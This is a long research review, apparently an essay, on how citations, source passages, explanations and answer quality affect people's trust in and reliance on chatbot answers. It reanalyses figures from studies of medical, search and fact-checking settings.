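When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but didn't open them. This 13-point difference doesn't reliably measure the effect of clicking, because the researchers randomized who saw links but not who opened them. People who click may be more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Those who opened sources spent about twice as long on each question and were also right more often when Theta was right (81.7% against 74.8%). They rated Theta's justifications lower, which could be a reason for clicking or a result of it.

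The randomized comparison is more reliable. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly about 27% of the time with links and 19.5% without them, so offering links added about 8 points. That average includes people who ignored the links.

The click comparison could even understate the value of opening a source. People opened links on a quarter of these questions. If links helped only when opened, the benefit of opening one would be 8 / 0.25, or 32 points. That seems too large, since it implies that the same people would have been right only about 5% of the time without links. Either chance inflated the 8 points, or links also affected people who didn't open them, for example by making them think for longer.

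Even the people who clicked the links were wrong on 63% of the questions that Theta got wrong. Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate, although they didn't check every statement. But a reader still has to find the line that matters and notice that it contradicts the answer.

### Citations that nobody checks

A citation can also raise trust without anyone reading it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations, one saw one per answer and another saw five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it.

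For some participants, the web addresses came from a Google search on the chatbot's answer. For others, they came from earlier participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. The researchers looked up even the relevant pages after the chatbot had written its answer, so the answer was not based on them.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did. After adjusting for demographic differences, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with irrelevant citations than with relevant ones.

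The paper states that citations raised trust even when they were random. But the increase from irrelevant citations over none, calculated from these two figures, is only about 0.13 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 0.2. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The experiment is better evidence that plausible-looking citations raise trust than that any citation does.

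Participants checked a citation, meaning they hovered over it, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. They trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't. When they checked an irrelevant citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but seeing an address unrelated to the question could also lower trust. People who had checked an irrelevant citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

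The researchers did not record which answers were correct, so nobody can tell whether the extra trust was misplaced. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a smaller comparison of commercial chatbots, found that people hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references on every platform. They remained satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

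More checking doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

### How often do citations support the text?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could correct Theta because its links led to useful pages. Several groups have tested how often links from commercial systems do the same.

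Oumi, an AI start-up, examined Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, it analysed 4,326 searches and found that the overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which made the overviews harder to verify. Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi used other AI models to judge the answers, including its own detector, but it checked their accuracy by hand and took that into account.

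Another audit gives a much lower figure. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that Xu and colleagues classified about 11% of 98,020 individual claims as insufficiently supported. The two results may be closer than they look, because Oumi counted whole answers. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with seven claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

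1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56

The audits covered different answers and used different standards, so the exact match is a coincidence. But most of a system's answers can contain an unsupported claim even when nearly all of its claims are supported. A reader who opens one citation and finds that it supports the claim has learned little about the rest of the answer.

Citation accuracy varies widely among deep research systems, which read many pages and write long reports. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used a different test and found that accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. It also found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses in the answers it examined were fabricated. The systems tested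 are at least several months old, and newer ones may do better.

A claim without support in the cited page may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims against all the pages a system had retrieved, and found that many were supported by pages it never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims were nearly as factual as those with a supporting citation (3.33 against 3.47 on the paper's scale). Claims with no support in any retrieved page were less factual. A user who follows the citation can't tell these claims from those supported by an uncited page, and may reject a true claim because the chatbot linked to the wrong page.

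A page can also support a claim but be unreliable itself. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the pages these chatbots cited, a detection tool classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such pages aren't always wrong, but a chatbot's agreement with a page written by another language model is weaker evidence than it appears.

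### Articles, passages and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 162 people checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm had picked as the best matches for the detail. The last group saw a language model's explanation of whether the detail was right.

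*To Believe or Not To Believe* gives the share of answers that people accepted and the share they judged correctly. From these, one can work out roughly how many wrong answers they accepted. If 30% of the answers are wrong:

Share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

The table uses this formula for the wrong answers and a similar one for the correct ones.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
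|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 25 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% | 5.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. People with an explanation accepted nearly all the correct answers and more than half of the wrong ones. Their discrimination was about 39 points, compared with about 65 in the other two groups. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, even though they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

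The paragraphs saved time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants rejected more correct answers with the paragraphs than with the article, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. All three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the article did significantly better than people with an explanation, and people with the paragraphs fell in between.

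The design favoured sources in one respect. The researchers asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against the wrong ones. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to defer to the explanation, which looked like an independent check. A model that really did check the answers might have helped them more.

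The comparison also depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the table's figures, if the AI were right more than about 82% of the time, people would make more correct judgements with explanations than with the article. But they would do so by accepting almost all of the AI's answers, including most of the wrong ones.

Both kinds of source help only if people use them, but the researchers excluded participants who had not opened the material. Passages may be easier to use than links. In the fact-checking experiment for *Show me the evidence* (2026), people could click to reveal two passages of evidence beside a model's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that 64% opened both passages for every claim and three people opened none. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this experiment, and some participants used the passages to spot persuasive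 but misleading explanations. Their task was to accept or decline each verdict, so they had more reason to read the evidence than someone asking a casual question.

### Passages that seem to support a wrong answer

Even experts can make a poor judgement after reading a passage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, along with the texts it cited, in which a model had highlighted the relevant sentences. The physicians judged whether each text supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

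The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Starting point and response | At least one text judged supportive | No text judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
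| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a text seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation meant to help people scrutinize an answer can end up replacing that scrutiny. They suggest that a passage may discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice this.

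Another possible explanation is that physicians whom CORA's answer had already persuaded were more willing to see support for it in the texts, which they rated after seeing the answer. The researchers did not vary the quality of the texts at random, and everyone saw citations, so the experiment can't establish that physicians would have resisted the wrong answers better without citations. The second row also contains only 48 decisions.

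Physicians also had some reason to defer to a supported answer. In disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a text seemed to support it and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. The physicians' sense of support therefore helped predict whether CORA was right. It failed in the minority of cases where a wrong answer came with a convincing text, and careful readers most need help with those errors.

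### Matching claims to evidence

Readers usually have to work out for themselves which part of a cited source supports which part of an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does some of this work. A language model splits both the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. Users can click on a claim to see the evidence for it. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer omitted, and a bar shows what share of the papers' relevant claims the answer covered.

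Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface for another. Each task was to improve a text of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. The ordinary interface already showed the exact source text behind a sentence, so the experiment tested what detailed matching adds to quoted passages and did not compare having sources with having none.

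Trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. This is a significant difference of medium size (p = .015, d = 0.44, where d is the difference in standard deviations). To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the original text survived:

Reliance = 1 − (word edits) / (number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, and the difference was not significant. Participants said they trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they didn't rewrite more of its text.

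Time pressure may explain part of this. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and each answer from the chatbot took about 90 seconds. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail significantly less usable, and some complained of clutter. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because the system was too slow for them to engage with it.

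The number of edits is also a crude measure of appropriate reliance. Someone who checks every claim will change little if the text is accurate, and rewriting can add mistakes. The researchers did not score whether the edits corrected errors. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. A short answer leaves out most of what four papers contain, so PaperTrail would display omissions even for a good answer, and some of the fall may have occurred only because the answers were short.

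### The full data

None of these experiments compared people who had the complete dataset behind an answer with people who had only an explanation. The full articles in *To Believe or Not To Believe* come closest, but they were short pieces for general readers. MindCoder's users said they preferred the interviews to its rationales, but nobody measured whether the interviews helped them catch errors. The 22 analysts who checked an AI system's answers about tables could all examine the data, so their results don't show what they would have missed without it.

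Full data should help people catch some errors that links and passages miss, because a passage selected to match an answer is unlikely to reveal the interviews that count against it or the half of a table that the model ignored. Park and colleagues' participants found omissions much harder to spot than contradictions, and someone who has only the model's text and a matching quotation has little chance of finding an omission.

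But the reader must know what to look for. In the earlier census example, redoing the division would confirm the 12% rise. If the town absorbed a suburb between the two censuses, the reader also needs to notice that the tables cover different areas.

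## How much does the quality of the answer itself drive trust?

People may care more about an answer than about the explanations and sources added to it. The analysts in Gao and colleagues' study, for example, mostly judged MindCoder by its results. But the "quality" of an answer can mean three things.

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot about her taxes. The chatbot's true accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, say 90%. Its experienced accuracy is what she has learned about that share, perhaps because the tax authorities accepted one return and sent back another. The perceived quality of an answer is how good it looks to her, which may depend on clear headings, exact figures or a confident tone.

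If a user can't check a chatbot's answers, their accuracy can affect her trust only through what she experiences or how the answers look. Imagine a second chatbot that writes in the same style but has a different accuracy, say 70%. As long as she never learns which answers were wrong, she has the same evidence about both chatbots and no reason to trust one more. Published test scores or a friend's advice could help her choose, but then she is relying on other people's experience. Correct answers may also look better than wrong ones, for instance because they contain fewer contradictions, but this connection is loose. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence in both right and wrong answers.

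### Learning from feedback

People adjust how much they rely on a model when they learn how often it is right. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had open-ended conversations with language models that gave them advice. Those who got feedback on the correct answers matched their reliance to the model's reliability.

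Participants did not adjust completely. Their reliance fell to about the level of chance (21%) only when they were very confident in their own answer and feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. They were also as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four rounds as by one that had been right. This last result presumably applies to participants who got no feedback, since the paper concludes that people rely on a model less only after getting feedback about its failures.

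Chatbot users get such feedback irregularly. People who notice only the errors that cause them trouble will overestimate a model's accuracy.

Even someone who checks every answer learns slowly. If a model is right with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, then:

Chance of seeing no error in n answers = pⁿ

A model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of giving ten answers without an error, compared with 20% for a model that is right 85% of the time. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore only weak evidence that a user has the better model.

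People's impressions of a system can also change when its accuracy does not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, people reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some only marked whether the system was right, while others also corrected its boxes. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. All groups thought it was getting worse over time, although its accuracy stayed the same. In the other two experiments, people reviewed a system that identified the topic of a text, and all groups thought it was getting better, although its accuracy didn't change either. These systems were not chatbots, but the results show that people can misjudge accuracy even when they review a system's answers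 one by one.

### Mistakes that people see

Users may not react at all when answer quality falls. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) observed 15 people using a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and secretly made some of its answers worse. In 16 of the 25 cases, the researchers' estimate of the participant's trust did not change, even though the system's trustworthiness score, shown on the screen, fell. The estimate was based mainly on whether the participant accepted the answer, so it could have missed mild doubts.

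When the chatbot corrected a flaw, estimated trust rose in five of nine cases and fell in three. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw that the user had not noticed. Nine cases are too few to establish this, but a larger experiment on human advisers found something similar.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a semester with a human adviser. They could not check the course rules themselves. In half of the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

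When the adviser worked without AI, participants who saw no mistake gave the adviser an average trust score of 84.6 out of 100, compared with 63.9 for those who saw one. When the adviser consulted the AI, the scores were 83.3 and 67.3. Whether there was a mistake accounted for 12% of the variation in these scores across the experiment. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the choice between a bare answer, a summary and a full trace accounted for 1.8% of the variation in trust. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the adviser experiment measured trust in a person rather than a model. Still, seeing a mistake seems to affect trust more than being shown a rationale does.

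The participants' reaction was reasonable. An adviser who overlooks one invalid course may overlook another, so the mistake is evidence about the adviser's reliability even if the final schedule is correct.

Trust in the AI assistant did not differ significantly between people who had seen it catch a mistake and people who had seen no mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues point out that the assistant was always correct and gave no reasons or indication of how certain it was, so participants had little basis for judging it. People may also expect software to find rule violations and not be impressed when it does. With only 109 people rating the assistant, the experiment could have missed a small gain in trust.

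### Answers that look better

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether people trust the better of two answers. They recruited 21 crowd workers and used 30 questions, such as how other frauds compare with Ponzi schemes. For each question, a program built the better answer from relevant passages that covered the topic well. It built the weaker one from passages that covered only one aspect of the topic, or used a language model to write it without any passages.

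Participants in the study first saw both answers without explanations and rated which they trusted more on a five-point scale. They then saw the same pair with one of three additions: a list of supporting passages, links between individual statements and passages, or a note on which aspects of the topic the answer covered or missed. If an answer had no sources, the addition showed this.

Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the additions and in 165 with them. In the other 216 comparisons without the additions, they either trusted the weaker answer more or trusted both equally. They trusted the weaker answer more in at least 69 of those, because in 69 comparisons they later switched from the weaker answer to the better one.

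Their comments suggest why. Participants often favoured a weaker answer that was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. One praised an answer for its "practical, named resources". Specific examples raised trust whether or not they were accurate. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi also found that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an answer seemed, even when its content was correct. One of their participants preferred bullet lists to continuous text.

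These preferences may be reasonable. Łajewska and Balog defined a better answer by its sources and coverage, and did not score correctness. A model can write a correct answer from memory, and someone who wants practical advice may have good reason to prefer a narrow answer that gives it.

The second-stage improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The additions were always truthful and in effect showed participants which answer was weaker, yet participants still did not favour the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. No group judged the pairs twice without additions, so some of the change could have come from a second look. Six of the workers also made 60% of the judgements.

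Links for individual statements moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons, a list of passages did so in 23, and notes on coverage in 19. These differences are too small to rank the three, so they don't quite support the paper's claim that listing sources had the strongest effect on trust, which it limits to factual or technical questions.

The second part is based on participants' comments. One wrote that an answer's numbers could not be verified without citations, and another wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". This makes sense, because a source can settle how a fraud worked but not which Marvel film is best. But Łajewska and Balog tested sources mostly on factual questions, and did not compare the effect of the same kind of source list on factual and subjective questions.

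### Accuracy compared with explanations

The classic experiment on whether accuracy or explanations matter more used a much simpler system than a language model. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again with a classifier's predictions beside them. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had decided the prediction or words picked at random. The researchers analysed results from 286 people, whose average trust on a five-point scale was as follows.

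| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Decisive words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. This is true across all the classifiers they tested, but mainly because one of them was nearly always wrong. Trust was 0.1 to 0.5 points lower for the classifier with 76% accuracy than for the one with 97%, depending on the explanation. Adding an explanation lowered trust by up to 0.4 points. The two effects were therefore about the same size for systems that people might use.

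Participants could also judge most of the tweets themselves, so they could see when the classifier was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy affects trust when people can recognise errors, but we can learn little from it about people who can't.

People's trust ratings also didn't match their behaviour. With the 97% classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no explanation. But when their own first label was right and the classifier's was wrong, only 6% switched to the wrong label without an explanation, compared with 17% when the explanation showed random words and 36% when it showed the decisive words. These percentages are rough, because each version had only about 32 people and each person had at most one chance to make this mistake. With the 76% classifier, the three rates were almost equal, at 11% to 13%.

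A more recent experiment also varied accuracy and explanations together. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. For each applicant, half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how features such as work experience and English skills had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained errors that participants could find by checking them against the CVs.

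Participants trusted the algorithm more when its scores were accurate (2.97 out of 5, against 2.53 when they were wrong). Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 14.7 points on average, and from the wrong scores by 26.9. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better but had almost no effect on their trust ratings. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to those scores than people who saw no charts.

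Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants whether each score was what they had expected. In a mediation analysis, their answers accounted for almost all of the effect of accuracy on trust. People trusted accurate scores more because those scores surprised them less, which fits the idea that accuracy affects trust only through what users notice. However, participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together, so distrust may have made a score seem more surprising. Without the CVs, they would also have had much less reason to find a low score surprising.

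Few experiments vary both a language model's accuracy and its explanations. Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues varied the explanation but kept the model's accuracy at 50% for everyone. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, varied both accuracy and explanations in a simulation where people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases. Trust and reliance were higher with the more accurate model, and trust in it grew over the 20 cases. But the study compared two styles of explanation and had no version without one.

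*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used two loan-approval models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust ranged from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. However, the study had only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation, and its published averages combine the two models, so they don't show how accuracy affected trust. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much of people's trust in a chatbot comes from its accuracy and how much from its explanations.

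### How the best interface depends on the model

A model's accuracy also determines how useful an explanation or a source is. Let p be the probability that the model is correct, a the share of correct answers that users agree with, and w the share of wrong answers that they agree with. On questions with two possible answers, users are right when they agree with a correct answer or reject a wrong one:

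User accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Kim and colleagues measured a and w in their experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, which was right half the time. When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with 67.2% of its correct answers and rejected 21.8% of its wrong ones. If p is 0.5, their accuracy is 0.5 × 67.2% + 0.5 × 21.8%, or 44.5%. The table gives the results for more accurate models, assuming these two rates stay the same.

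| Shown with the answer | Model right 50% of the time | Right 75% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| User accepts everything | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Sources alone work best for the least accurate model, because they help people reject wrong answers. As the model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so accepting the correct ones matters more. Explanations alone start to work better than sources alone when the model is right about 75% of the time.

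The last row is the most awkward for designers of these interfaces. If the model is right 90% of the time, people with both an explanation and sources would score 74.2%, while someone who accepted every answer without reading would score 90%. Accepting every answer would score higher than having both an explanation and sources once the model is right more than about 53% of the time.

Something similar may have happened in a separate experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants got 37.0% of difficult problems right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers had told them that the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. If it was as accurate in the experiment, participants would have done far better by copying every prediction. Explanations raised participants' confidence but did not improve their accuracy.

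The table assumes that a and w stay fixed as p changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. People who learn that a model is usually right tend to rely on it more, so they would probably accept more of both its correct and its wrong answers, and their overall accuracy would move towards the last row. A better model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Kim and colleagues also used questions that most people get wrong, and people would probably reject fewer correct answers to ordinary questions. The point at which explanations overtake sources could therefore be well above or below 75%, but sources should still lose some of their advantage as models improve.

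User accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that acting on a correct answer brings a benefit of 1, acting on a wrong one does k times as much harm, and rejecting an answer has no effect. Then:

Average benefit per answer = p × a − k × (1 − p) × w

When a model is right 90% of the time, people do better with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone if k is below about 6.7. If k is higher, sources alone are better, because people accept fewer wrong answers without the explanation. k might be 1 in a pub quiz, but it could easily be 20 for someone deciding whether to sign a contract.

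Sources alone are the best option only when k is between about 7.5 and 9.7, because Theta's users were so bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Below that range, people would do better to accept every answer, and above it, even people with sources alone would do better to ignore the model.

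## Are explanations more useful to experienced users?

Most of the results so far are averages over people who know a subject well and people who don't, but an explanation could affect these groups very differently. In the small MindCoder study by Gao and colleagues, only analysts familiar with the limitations of language models valued detailed rationales. That finding is about what people wanted, not whether experienced users also make better decisions with a rationale.

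### Three kinds of experience

"Experience" can mean knowledge of the subject, familiarity with language models or familiarity with the particular problem. A pharmacist, for example, may know a great deal about drugs but have never used a chatbot. Each kind could make an explanation more or less useful.

Suppose a chatbot says that two drugs are safe to take together and explains why. A pharmacist might notice that the explanation leaves out an enzyme that breaks down both drugs, an omission most patients would miss. But she may also have no use for the explanation, because she already knows the answer or knows which reference book to open.

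Someone who has often seen chatbots make mistakes may inspect a rationale more closely, or may distrust it and check the answer elsewhere.

A pharmacist who asks a model about two drugs she looked up last week can spot a wrong answer without reading the explanation. Similarly, the few participants in the study by Palod and colleagues who knew a solution did best when they were shown only the answer. But the pharmacist could also find the faulty step more quickly if she did read the explanation.

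### What experienced users ask for

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation in response, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. The AI in these devices is not a language model, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

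Only three of the 20 participants spontaneously asked for formal explanation methods, such as a ranking of the factors that most influenced the output. Nine saw little value in technical details like the type of algorithm. Eleven raised concerns about the output, especially whether it was safe and helped patients. Some wanted evidence they could examine themselves. Three clinicians interested in research wanted the raw data, and one wanted links to relevant publications.

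Experts may still benefit from explanations that few of them ask for. One clinician described a project in which an algorithm's prediction depended on a hormone level. The data scientist liked this result, but the clinician recognised it as "complete nonsense" medically, because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a medication that doctors gave to the very sick.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, asked 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany about language models specifically. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week. They described these ways of checking its output:

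| Way of checking | Trainees who described it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with guidelines or other standard references | 12 |
| Judging it by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Checking the sources that the AI cited | 6 |
| Questioning the AI about its answer | 6 |

Trainees who described using references they already trusted outnumbered those who described checking the AI's own sources by two to one. This makes sense, because 12 of the 17 had noticed false or contradictory output, including invented references. The list has no separate item for reading the model's reasons, though a doctor who judges whether an answer is plausible presumably reads some of them. The counts are based on what trainees mentioned in interviews, and nobody observed how often they did any of these things.

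The software professionals in *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) were more interested in explanations. The 27 participants, who had a median of ten years' experience, rated short texts in which GPT-4.1 explained boundaries in a program's behaviour, where a small change in the input changes the output. For example, an email checker might accept an address with one dot in the name but reject it with two dots in a row.

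About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% negative. Participants wanted links to official standards and detail suited to the reader's expertise. Beginners might need definitions of technical terms, while experts might want the full specification. One participant said the explanations had helped a lot with errors in an unfamiliar area.

Even experienced professionals can miss an error in an explanation that they could find by checking the outputs on the screen. One explanation wrongly stated that moving from the year 199 to the year 200 changes the year in the output from three digits to four. The outputs shown were 0199-08-05 and 0200-08-05, where both years have four digits. Participants gave this explanation a median of 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but the median for correctness was 3, the neutral option, so at least half of them did not mark it as incorrect.

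These studies don't support the claim that only experienced users want rationales, if "experienced" means knowing the subject. Most of the clinicians knew their field well and did not ask for explanations of how the AI worked. The software professional who praised the explanations did so because of a gap in their knowledge. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In one of them, experts rated the AI's explanations lower in quality than non-experts did.

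Gao and colleagues' claim was about familiarity with the limits of language models, though, and there is little other evidence on that. The closest comes from two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review. In one, clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated an AI tool as more useful but performed worse with it. In the other, knowledge of AI had no effect on performance. Both studies were about AI tools in general rather than rationales, so the claim remains plausible but almost untested.

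### Radiologists and three formats

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether explanations help people who know the subject well. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, which gave 2,020 assessments. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

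The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- The single diagnosis came with no explanation or a very brief one.
- The list gave five candidate diagnoses, starting with the most likely, with a short justification for each.
- The step-by-step explanation set out the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

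| Shown to radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. For the list, the last two columns show how often radiologists adopted the first item.

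Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI (p = .001). It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (p = .040) and the list group by 9.7 points (p = .004). GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only when step-by-step explanations are compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with a single diagnosis. They also followed 94% of its correct diagnoses when the step-by-step explanation was faulty, compared with 91% when it was sound. If they were checking the reasoning closely, one would expect them to have followed fewer diagnoses when the explanation was faulty.

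The list led to the most overreliance. Radiologists usually adopted its first item when that item was wrong, even though the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. That can't explain the errors in the three cases where the list included the correct diagnosis.

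Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from GPT-4's higher accuracy in that format. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and one more correct case can add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with a single diagnosis (p = .016).

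When the researchers then kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists' accuracy in these cases was 90% with the single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the step-by-step explanation. These percentages are consistent with there being only eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. This second check therefore provides little evidence about whether an explanation helps radiologists catch errors.

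Spitzer and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They tested one specialty at one point in time, used short written cases instead of real patients, and did not assess how much harm the mistakes could do. They also can't fully rule out that the radiologists in the step-by-step group happened to be more skilled.

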